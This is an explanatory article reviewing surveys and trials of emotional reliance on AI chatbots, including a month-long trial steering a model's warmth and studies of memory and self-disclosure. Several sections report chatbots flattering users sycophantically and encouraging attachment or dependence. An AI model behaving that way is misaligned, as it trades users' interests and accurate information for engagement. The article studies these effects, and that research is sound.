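# Designing AI systems for emotionally vulnerable users: trust, dependence and the limits of the AI's role

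## Emotional use of chatbots and the terms needed to discuss it

Many people who use AI chatbots for homework, code and recipes also use them for comfort, company or help managing their feelings. A chatbot's design can affect how much these people trust it and depend on it. Some of them are grieving, very young, ill or alone, and a design that other users hardly notice may harm them.

People used chatbots emotionally before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, made the practice common. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's own sentences back into questions. Psychologists and media scholars still speak of the "ELIZA effect", which *Emotional Reliance on AI* (Cheong, Chen and colleagues) describes as the over-attribution of human traits to machines. Later companion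 programs picked their replies from scripts and stored responses. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these programs were narrow and repetitive, but they were also predictable. Large language models compose each reply afresh and can draw on earlier conversations, so a user can go for months without meeting a limit as obvious as the ones ELIZA's users soon found in its script.

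A *companion app*, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot designed for ongoing social, emotional or romantic interaction. A *general-purpose assistant*, such as ChatGPT or Claude, handles many tasks, and people also talk to it about their troubles. Most emotional use happens on general-purpose assistants, even though companion apps cause most of the alarm.

### How common emotional use is

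In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults, a sample matched to the census, before enrolling them in a trial of AI conversation. Over the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for company, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had, 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% used AI designed for companionship. Younger people were more likely to have sought such conversations, and heavy AI users were eleven times as likely as others to have done so.

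American figures are lower. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026, in which about half used chatbots. Pew Research Center's chart *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts use for emotional support or advice at 10% and use for companionship at 4%. Among adults under 30, one in five had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

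Much of the gap between 33% and 10% probably comes from the question's wording, since "social interaction" includes a lot of idle chat that isn't support. People willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may also like the technology more than most people do, even in a sample that matches the census.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), Elon University's poll of internet-using US adults from 18 to 22 May 2026, gives a third figure, 27%. This is nearly three times the Pew figure from three months earlier because Elon also counted use for entertainment. It included anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, of which amusement was the most common. Of the people counted, 32% had discussed their feelings or things on their minds with AI and 20% had used it when lonely. That is about 9% and 5% of internet-using adults, close to Pew's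 10% and 4%. Both polls also agree with the British survey about which chatbots people use. In Elon's group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. Some had turned an assistant into a companion themselves, with 19% giving their chatbot a name and 16% customising its personality.

The spread is even wider for young Americans. The main recent surveys are McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, also for Pew; RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026); Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026); and a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health organisation, which NPR covered in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

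| Survey | Respondents | Date | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13–17 | September–October 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| RAND | 1,009 aged 12–21 | November 2025 | Mental health advice | Nearly 1 in 5 |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9–17 | March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% of those who use AI |
| JED, via NPR | 5,500 students aged 9–17 | Reported October 2026 | Schoolwork, and also companionship or use when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |

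The bottom row needs the most care because its category is very broad. One 17-year-old interviewed by NPR has a chatbot put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed. A student like her might well count, although she is asking for help with planning. The Common Sense figure also needs adjusting, since 86% of the children surveyed used AI, so 37% of users is about 32% of all children. Between an eighth and a third of American teenagers have probably discussed their feelings with a chatbot. The share may be rising. The Washington Times (2026) reported that RAND's exact result was 19.2%, compared with 13.1% in a similar earlier survey.

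In 2025 Common Sense Media announced that nearly three in four teenagers had used "AI companions", a much larger figure that still circulates. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the 1,060 respondents, surveyed in April and May of that year, used a definition that could include ChatGPT and Claude as well as Replika and Character.AI. The figure therefore doesn't show how many teenagers use companion apps.

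### Reliance, overreliance and harm

These percentages don't distinguish people who are helped from people who are in trouble. Nguyen and colleagues offer three terms for making that distinction.

*Emotional reliance* is turning to an AI for comfort or for help managing feelings. For example, a 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he was scared of failing a chemistry test and kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. Emotional reliance is not harmful in itself.

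*Emotional overreliance* is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. An example is a woman who consults a chatbot after every quarrel with her sister, no longer talks to anyone else about the quarrels, and feels unable to decide whether she is angry until she has read the reply.

*Relational harm* is damage to a person's wellbeing or human relationships that arises through the relationship with the AI. The same woman suffers relational harm if she stops seeing her sister because evenings with the chatbot are easier. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately distinguish it from overreliance, which concerns how someone uses the AI rather than what happens as a result. Neither implies the other, since one person can use a chatbot compulsively with no visible damage and another can be badly hurt by a chatbot she consults once a week.

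It is hard to say when emotional reliance on a chatbot becomes overreliance. In decision support, where software advises a person on a judgement such as a diagnosis or a loan, researchers have a fairly clear test. The user over-relied if the output was wrong or harmful and the user accepted it anyway. This test works because the output can be compared with a right answer, but a consoling message to a man whose dog has died has no right answer. Counting hours or messages doesn't help much either, because someone would first have to decide how much comfort from a machine is too much, and people differ enormously in how much comfort they want from anybody.

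Nguyen and colleagues therefore look at the character of the reliance and treat its warning signs as patterns that an observer can find in conversations. This is an improvement, but the observer still has to know what the AI is displacing, and a transcript will often leave that out. One respondent in the Elon poll, isolated by poor health, wrote, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." That is close to exclusive reliance, but illness seems to have already emptied this person's social life, so the chatbot may not be displacing any human contact. The same words would mean something quite different from a student who has begun to turn down invitations.

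*Attachment* is a felt bond with the AI. Someone who feels a small pang on closing the app at night and looks forward to opening it again is attached. Kirk and colleagues' core measure was the sadness participants reported each week when their conversations ended. They added three markers: feeling understood, wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions or acting on its advice, and feeling comfortable sharing personal information. These markers and the bond don't always occur together. A person may follow a chatbot's advice daily and feel nothing at the thought of losing it. Among the people Elon counted, 24% would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot and 36% would not miss it at all.

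Researchers dispute whether such a bond is the same as attachment between people. One reason for doubt is that the bond is one-sided. Cheong and colleagues observe that the software never tires or takes offence, and that the user is not obliged to give anything back.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is for the task at hand. A man with roughly calibrated trust might let a chatbot help him word a condolence letter but ask a pharmacist whether he can drink alcohol while on his new tablets. In the Elon poll, 46% had complete or a lot of trust in the information and advice they got from AI. Whether that is too much depends on how good the advice was. Many users may not know enough to judge this. Only 35% of the children in the Common Sense survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones.

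### Vulnerability, training and design

A *vulnerable user* is a person whose circumstances, age or mental state make harm from a given design more likely. Vulnerability may be lasting, as with a chronic illness or years of isolation, or temporary, as with a bereavement, a divorce or a bad week after losing a job. A man who opened an account to get help with spreadsheets can become vulnerable overnight when his wife dies, and a company that assesses its users only at sign-up will not detect the change.

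Vulnerability also makes the statistics hard to interpret. JED's researchers found that young people who use AI when in emotional distress report poorer mental health, but they could not tell whether the AI contributed to the distress or the distress led people to use the AI. The same uncertainty applies to the Common Sense survey, in which 45% of the AI users who often or sometimes felt lonely had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely.

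The way a chatbot behaves toward these users comes largely from *post-training*. A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. In post-training, developers then shape its behavior with examples of good replies and with ratings, adjusting the model to produce more of what raters preferred. Kirk and colleagues see a mismatch between these ratings, which typically reflect approval in brief, isolated exchanges, and people's use of the model, which can last months. A reply that pleases a rater can still be bad for someone who hears replies like it every night for a year.

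A chatbot trait can encourage reliance without anyone planning it. At a 2025 workshop, Cheong and colleagues asked thirteen researchers to map what makes chatbots emotionally powerful. The participants judged most of the visible behaviour, such as instant replies and an even temper, to be intentional, but they thought most of the technical methods, including training on human ratings, contributed by accident.

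Six design choices do most of the work, and several bring a term of their own:

- **Warmth** is how friendly and personal the replies sound. Taken further it becomes *relationship-seeking behaviour*, conduct that invites a bond, such as simulated emotion, claimed experiences and expressed interest in the user.
- **Memory** is what the product stores about a user and brings into later conversations. It feeds on *self-disclosure*, telling another party personal or sensitive things about oneself. In the Elon poll 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people.
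- **Agreement** turns into *sycophancy* when the model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interests. In the same poll 35% said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much.
- **The handling of goodbyes** covers what the chatbot does when a user tries to leave, and what the company does when it retires a model that people have grown fond of.
- **Replies to distress** raise the matter of a *role boundary*, a limit on what the AI presents itself as, or does, in a person's life, such as not posing as a therapist or a sole confidant.
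- **Product limits** are restrictions that the company builds around the conversation, such as an age check or a cap on session length.

The workshop participants disagreed about which features developers should remove. They singled out sycophancy and human-like self-presentation as clear risks, but some wanted designers to curb both while others thought users should still be able to choose.

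## How warmth and friendliness in the model produce attachment

People who want a friend tend to choose a friendly chatbot, so if they grow attached, the chatbot's manner may have had little to do with it. Observing ordinary users therefore can't settle the workshop's argument about human-like self-presentation. Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by assigning people to chatbots at random. They made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to openly affectionate, and paid British adults to each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

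### A dial for warmth

The obvious way to make a chatbot friendlier is to write it an instruction. But a participant can undo an instruction by asking the chatbot to behave differently, so the researchers used a *steering vector*. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or fragment of a word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations while the model runs:

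h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, v for the steering vector, and λ (lambda) for the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ pushes its replies towards a trait, and a negative λ pushes them away from it.

The trait was relationship-seeking behaviour, which the researchers took to include humour, a distinct personality and gradual self-disclosure by the model. To find v, they assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They trained v so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the others less likely, while subtracting it did the reverse. They trained 32 candidate vectors and chose one that worked at layer 31 of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could not use ChatGPT or Claude. Llama-3.1-70B is older and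 far smaller than the leading systems, and nobody knows whether a more fluent model would produce stronger attachment or just more durable enjoyment.

At λ = +1 the model was at its warmest and most sociable, and at λ = −1 it was cold, formal and distant. In a calibration study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose linearly with λ while the replies stayed coherent. Between −1 and +1, most scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's. Steering was also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model's warmth changed by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only written instructions.

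However, the steered model's sycophancy score rose along with its warmth, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. People who talked to the warm versions therefore probably got more agreement as well. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly reports that suppressing a model's positive emotional directions, such as "loving" and "happy", makes it less sycophantic but also harsher.

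Agreement alone can make a chatbot seem caring. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave two chatbots the same instructions on tone and varied only whether they affirmed the user's views. Participants rated the affirming chatbot higher on emotional support. Some of the effect attributed to warmth in Kirk's trials may therefore come from agreement, since the design of those trials can't separate the two.

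Ordinary chatbots are already fairly friendly, so λ = 0 does not mean neutral. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants rated a supposedly neutral chatbot 4.78 for warmth, above the middle of the scale, and a deliberately warm one 5.66. Kirk and colleagues' main comparison is between the two versions above zero, which are warmer than usual, and the two below zero, which the researchers made colder than usual. A company that made its normal chatbot a little friendlier would probably see smaller effects than those reported below.

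### The two trials

The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults and randomly assigned about 400 to each value of λ. It also randomly assigned half the participants to choose from 25 emotional and personal topics, such as health, career and relationships, and half to debate UK policy with the AI, which argued in favour of each proposal. Half had a model with memory, which received summaries of their earlier chats and an instruction to use them. Conversations lasted five to ten minutes. Of the people who started, 91% reached the final session, so dropouts can't explain much of the results.

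A separate study offered 1,506 people from the same pool a single session, then a survey about a month later. Comparing the two studies helps to show which effects need repeated contact, but this is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each study because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other.

### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from research on addiction. *Liking* is the pleasure a person gets from an experience, and *wanting* is the drive to have it again. The two usually occur together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes and no longer enjoy them. The researchers measured liking by asking participants after each chat to rate how likeable and engaging the AI was, from 0 to 100. They measured wanting by asking every Friday how far participants agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are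 finished this week".

In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, a 62% drop before rounding. About half of this drop came from participants growing bored with the warm versions, whose ratings fell 0.17 points per session, and the rest came from the cold versions, whose ratings rose 0.19. The warm versions lost roughly three points out of 100 over the month, so "declining appeal" is accurate, but the decline was mild. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful. The difference was 0.22 points, well within chance, and did not change over time.

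The effect of friendliness may last longer when the chatbot has a practical task. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared versions of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. Participants' intention to follow its suggestions fell slightly over time, but the empathetic version did better over time than the one without empathy. People can tire of a coach's cheerfulness and still take its advice. Each participant tried more than one version, so their impressions of one may have affected their responses to the next.

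Wanting, by contrast, increased. Sadness at parting was 6.04 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose in every group, by 1.92 points a week on average, and rose faster with warmer models. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI. It seems more likely that people noticed near the end that they would miss it than that their attachment grew steadily through the month.

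People also felt better understood by the warm versions, by 10.34 points. This feeling faded in all groups, by 1.70 points a week, and faded faster with warmer models. Kirk and colleagues emphasize that participants grew sadder at parting while feeling less understood. A long marriage also loses its novelty, but the couple ought to feel closer.

This result most needs another trial, because Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite. In their three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, participants came to feel more understood by the AI with both a sycophantic chatbot and a neutral one, though neither remembered earlier conversations. Ibrahim's team asked about this feeling after every session, while Kirk's team asked once a week. Ibrahim's participants also brought personal dilemmas, while half of Kirk's discussed policy. Either difference might matter, but Kirk's team found the decline with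 emotional topics too.

Whether this amounts to attachment depends on how strict the test is. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) requires, among other things, that the person seek contact voluntarily, that the relationship outlast the first few weeks of novelty, and that distress appear at a real interruption and not just an imagined one. The Friday question comes fairly close to testing the last requirement, since the week's chats really had finished. The evidence is weaker on the other two, because participants were paid £12 an hour to attend and the trial lasted only about as long as the novelty does.

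People who choose a companion app and stay with it seem to feel much sadder about losing it than people in Kirk's sample of the general population, whose average sadness at parting was somewhere in the forties out of 100. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were fond of, though less than a pet.

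### Saying goodbye, and coming back

Since people may give the answers they think a researcher wants, the team also tested what participants would do. At the end of the study, the team told them that the servers were about to shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. Even so, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported more sadness than the rest (65.6 versus 35.9).

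Some of these goodbyes are surely good manners, since people also say "please" to chatbots. But after a single session, the odds of a goodbye were half as high, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. The higher rate after a month suggests that some attachment had built up, although the warning about comparing the two studies still applies.

Goodbyes were less clearly linked to warmth. They were most common with moderately warm models but also fairly common with the coldest, so the average difference between warm and cold models was indistinguishable from zero. After saying goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% of people felt worse about the AI, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings.

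Participants who had talked to warm versions also thought it likelier that they would seek AI companionship in future, by 5.83 points. A single session made no detectable difference to this a month later. The subject of the conversations mattered as well, and for some outcomes it mattered more than the model's manner:

| Outcome (0–100 scale) | Warm versus cold versions | Emotional versus political topics |
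|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 | No clear difference |
| Likeable | +5.44 | +2.08 |
| Helpful | No clear difference | −4.34 |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.50 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 | +5.42 |

Reliance here covers following the AI's advice and wanting to consult it outside the scheduled chats. Based on these figures, someone who discusses a troubled marriage with a curt assistant will probably come to rely on it more than someone who argues about tax with an affectionate one. Making the model colder would leave much of that reliance in place.

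A trial conducted with OpenAI supports the finding about topics, though it did not vary warmth. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 981 people who had used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days and had been randomly assigned a kind of topic. Among those given personal topics, the share who would choose to talk to an AI about personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (they could choose both). Neither share changed much among people given impersonal topics.

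Participants whose ChatGPT more often expressed affection or validated their feelings were also more likely to choose AI at the end. But people who share more of their troubles get more sympathetic replies, and they may also be the most willing to keep confiding in AI. Controlling for earlier preferences helped, but Shi's team still couldn't rule out this explanation.

Shi and colleagues also ran shorter experiments in which people talked for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Immediately afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to the stranger. This doesn't contradict Kirk's finding that one session had no detectable effect, because Kirk's team compared a warm AI with a cold one and asked a month later. Both teams asked people what they would do but didn't track whom they actually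 turned to.

### A moderate dose does most

More warmth did not always mean more attachment. Engagement, sadness at parting, perception of the AI as a friend and desire for future companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues liken this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that mentions its childhood holidays may put people off in the same way.

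The position of the peak is approximate because the researchers tested only five doses, and the true maximum could lie well to either side of 0.5. But the general shape still matters for spotting risky designs. A reviewer looking for declarations of love would miss the chatbot most likely to create a bond, because that chatbot is just pleasant to talk to.

Memory had surprisingly little effect. Participants noticed it, rating the AI's recall at 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without, but it did not make the AI more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it did not affect their health. It made the AI seem slightly more like a friend (2.98 points) and AI in general seem more conscious (4.53 points). Warmth may have produced some of the same feeling, since among participants whose model had no memory, the warm versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones.

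### One more person in 23

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting diverge sharply, so Kirk and colleagues fitted a trend to each participant's ratings and sorted people into four groups. Liking for the AI and sadness at parting from it both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the AI more but grew less sad at parting. The remaining 23.0% grew sadder at parting but liked the AI less, which the researchers call a dependency profile.

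Warm models made this profile more common. The researchers express the increase as a *number needed to harm* (NNH), a measure from epidemiology of how many people must meet a risk before one more of them is affected:

NNH = 1 / (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

The NNH for warm versus cold models is 23, so the difference in risk is 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. The paper doesn't report the two risks, but they can be estimated using its odds ratio of 1.28. If 21% of people with cold models fit the profile, their odds are 0.21/0.79, or 0.266. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340 for the warm group, which is a probability of 0.340/1.340, or 25.4%. The gap is 4.4 points, close to the 4.3 points implied by the NNH. So warmth raised the share from about 21% to about 25%.

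Emotional topics, compared with political ones, also had an NNH of 23. The NNH was 11 for people who had both a warm model and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither. That is a difference of about 9 percentage points between the groups, and the odds ratio of 1.70 fits a rise from about 18% to about 27%. This combination is the closest of the three to what companion apps offer.

The 18% is as important as the 27%. Nearly a fifth of the people who spent a month discussing government policy with an AI built to be aloof still fit the "dependency" profile, so the profile must be capturing a good deal besides dependence. It counts only the direction of each trend, so a participant who got slightly bored and was slightly sorry when the study ended would qualify. It also doesn't measure compulsive use, since the researchers set the schedule. The statistical evidence for the NNH of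 23 for warmth is modest (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test), though the evidence for the combination is much stronger (p = 0.002).

Public accounts of the trial have been less careful. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen (2025) said that people "actually sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less", but the trial measured only their intentions to seek it. The talk's written summary goes further and calls the patterns "addiction-like". The trial supports a narrower but still uncomfortable claim, that people randomly assigned a warm model more often ended up missing it even though they had come to enjoy it less.

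### Effects on health and on beliefs about AI

The model's warmth had no clear effect on users' average health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Users of the warm and cold versions did not differ on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or reliably on social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow, so a large average effect over one month is very unlikely, though a few people could still have fared badly without noticeably changing the average.

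Warm models improved people's mood immediately after a chat by 2.53 points more than cold ones did, but the improvement shrank as the sessions went on.

People assigned emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those assigned politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm. Compared with people who had a single session, those who talked about their feelings for a month were no better or worse off, while those who debated policy were better off. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing studies to which people were not randomly assigned. The size of the benefit for the political group is also uncertain because the printed figures don't fit together, with an estimate of 0.09 almost at the bottom of an interval from 0.08 to 0.25.

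Warmth had its largest effect on whether people saw the AI as a tool or a friend. On a scale from tool to friend, participants with warm versions rated it 14.48 points closer to "friend". They had formed this view by the end of the first week and kept it. On average, participants still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend.

After a month with a warm version, people were also 11.01 points more inclined to say that other AI assistants *seem* conscious, and 4.93 points more inclined to believe that such systems really are conscious, have feelings or can suffer. A single session did not detectably change this second belief. A user who thinks the chatbot may mind being left has an extra reason to stay, although the researchers did not test whether the belief has this effect.

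### Why training would favour warmth

Kirk and colleagues point out that post-training relies on ratings of brief exchanges, which are collected when relationship-seeking behaviour is most appealing. A rater who resembled their average participant would favour the warm version by 11 points on the first day. Those ratings would not show that the advantage had shrunk to 4 points a month later, or that the user was now sadder to leave.

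Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people chat briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

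Collecting ratings after a month would weaken the pull towards warmth but not reverse it, because participants still enjoyed the warm versions more after twenty sessions. Developers who wanted to reverse it would have to reward something other than enjoyment. They could try rewarding helpfulness, since participants found warm and cold versions equally helpful, but this would work only if raters can distinguish a useful reply from a pleasant one.

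This remains an inference, because Kirk's team did not train a model on ratings. They did look for the expected trend by sending 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and having GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking behaviour from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 matched Llama steered at λ = 0.28, a little over halfway from no steering to the strength that produced the most attachment. The trend fits the argument about ratings, but it would also appear if companies had made their models friendlier because they thought friendlier products sell.

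More recent evidence suggests that companies have a good deal of choice in how much their models encourage attachment. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played a user who, in most conversations, grew steadily more attached or dependent, or treated the chatbot increasingly as a person. It also scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the user. Anthropic's two models averaged 0.14 and 0.26, OpenAI's both about 0.40, Google's about 0.80 and 0.82, and xAI's 0.82 and 0.99. Large and small models from the same company behaved alike, so size can't be the main cause of the differences. Singh and colleagues conclude that the main cause is probably post-training.

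They also had a second AI judge, GPT-5.2, score everything. The two judges ranked the eight models almost identically, which is reassuring because the main judge was an Anthropic model and Anthropic's models had done best. But the highest average was 7.1 times the lowest according to the first judge and only 2.4 times according to the second, and in 7 of 24 planned comparisons the judges disagreed about whether the user's escalation had made a model's replies worse or better. Kirk and colleagues relied on one AI judge for their trend across 100 models. The upward direction is probably right, but a different judge could well have produced a figure quite different from 0.95.

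## How memory and self-disclosure build trust

Memory may affect how much people tell a chatbot, even though it did not make one more likeable or engaging in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. If a man mentions his divorce on Monday and the chatbot asks on Tuesday how the call with his lawyer went, he has a reason to say more. His answer gives the chatbot more to bring up on Wednesday.

### How one disclosure leads to the next

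Trust begins to build before the user has said anything personal, because a chatbot is available at any hour and nobody is there to look shocked. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) collected Reddit posts, probably written by teenagers, about companion chatbots. Some described turning to a chatbot because parents were unavailable, friends didn't know how to respond, or professional help was hard to arrange. One poster said they could speak freely because no real person was there to judge them.

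Suppose a student then admits that she has stopped going to lectures. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting, especially with exams so close, and asks what her mornings are like. She will probably take this as understanding, because the reply is about her in particular. People have responded socially to much cruder machines. In experiments in the 1980s and 1990s, Clifford Nass and other researchers found that people applied norms such as politeness to computers without consciously believing the machines were human. Researchers call this idea "computers are social actors". Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, point out that desktop computers may now be too ordinary to have this effect, but a chatbot that asks the student about her mornings gives her much more to respond to.

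A week later, the chatbot asks the student whether she made it to Thursday's lecture. The language model is usually only reading notes that the product saved from earlier chats, and has not learned anything about her since. But the question suggests to her that somebody has kept her in mind, and she may explain that she stopped attending after a panic attack.

Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973, describes this last step between people. Relationships deepen as people disclose more topics, in more detail, and more intimate ones. Friends usually do this in both directions, so each comes to know something that could embarrass the other, whereas only the student has taken that risk in her conversations with the chatbot.

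### Whether memory drives the sequence

For *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 university students talk to a voice chatbot with memory for about five minutes a day over ten days and rate each session on seven-point scales. Of the five things the students rated, only their comfort with disclosing rose reliably, by 0.08 points a session. When a student rated feeling remembered one point higher, their comfort with disclosing was 0.17 points higher in the next session.

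Students' sense of being remembered depended on more than how well the chatbot recalled past conversations. They rated its memory higher after sessions they had enjoyed, and the rating covered both whether it remembered past conversations and whether it understood the student. One student stopped trying to build a relationship with the chatbot after it forgot the name of the student's cat, and used it for speaking practice instead.

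Every student had the version with memory, so these results can't show that memory caused the extra disclosure. Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this by random assignment. The study analysed 992 people who each had five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships. One group's chatbot had no personal information, another's received summaries of earlier sessions, and a third's received a summary of a survey the participant had completed beforehand.

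Over the five days, people in every group felt closer to the chatbot and rated their conversations as more intimate, and memory did not increase either rating further. But the number of pieces of personal information in people's messages rose by 0.25 a session with memory and 0.16 without, so people may tell a chatbot with memory more without noticing. This analysis was exploratory, however, and the difference in average counts (3.34 versus 3.04) was not quite statistically significant. A simpler explanation than growing trust is that memory lets a chatbot ask follow-up questions, which people then answer.

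### What repeated contact does

Repeated contact may matter more than memory. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.AI. Respondents rated how human and capable their companion seemed, how much talking to it felt like being with a friend, how much they engaged with it and disclosed to it, and how attached to it and dependent on it they were. The researchers expected each step in this sequence to predict the next. They tested 840 versions of the sequence, using different measures for each step, and the data supported all except those that measured whether disclosures were positive or negative in tone.

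Respondents answered everything in one survey, so the data can't establish which link came first. When the researchers put engagement and disclosure before the sense of friendship, the data still supported about half of the chains. The more informative result is that engagement consistently predicted attachment and dependence once the researchers accounted for the other measures, but disclosure did not. Their definition of engagement includes some exchange of personal information, so it overlaps with disclosure. Still, people may grow attached to a companion they mostly joke with, and discouraging confessions would not necessarily prevent that.

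The researchers then invited 139 of these people to chat once a week for four weeks with Study Bot, a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their records confirmed that all 139 had used a companion repeatedly. From the second week, Study Bot had access to earlier sessions. The first week was completed by 110 people, and 84 completed the fourth. The table shows how much lower they rated Study Bot than their own companion, on seven-point scales.

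| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Hwang and colleagues report that participants' ratings of Study Bot began to converge on their ratings of their own companions in week 3, and count 16 of their 22 measures as converging. But attachment ratings were already close in week 1, after a single chat, probably because participants carried over feelings about their own companion or habits of answering such questions. Much of the later convergence was therefore a recovery from a dip in week 2. Depth of disclosure changed more steadily, which is better evidence of a developing relationship. But less engaged participants were more likely to drop out, which could narrow the gap in disclosure without anyone disclosing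 more.

### Why the exchange feels mutual

Namvarpour and colleagues tried to explain why users feel that a chatbot gives something back. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, filtered them by keyword, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to pick out those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. The model also extracted quotations, and the researchers kept only the 17,053 that matched the posts word for word. Software grouped these by topic, and two researchers read and interpreted the groups. In a check of 1,000 posts, GPT-4o-mini was right about 95% of the posts it labelled as teenagers', but it missed about a quarter of the posts teenagers had written. The researchers did not verify the posters' ages.

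The researchers call the feeling of mutual exchange *perceived reciprocity* and trace it to three sources. In *contingent communication*, each reply fits what the user has just said, so the chatbot seems to be paying attention. *Relational continuity* is the sense that past conversations are part of an ongoing relationship. Some users worked hard to maintain it by writing biographies, correcting forgotten details and saving prompts. A stable name, a personality and apparent feelings can create *perceived subjectivity*, the impression that somebody is there. One poster knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot.

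A product can have one of these without the others. A character in a novel may have a rich personality but can't answer a reader, and ELIZA could answer but kept no shared history. This may also help explain why memory made so little difference in the DeepMind trial. All the participants already had a chatbot that responded closely to what they said, so memory added only continuity.

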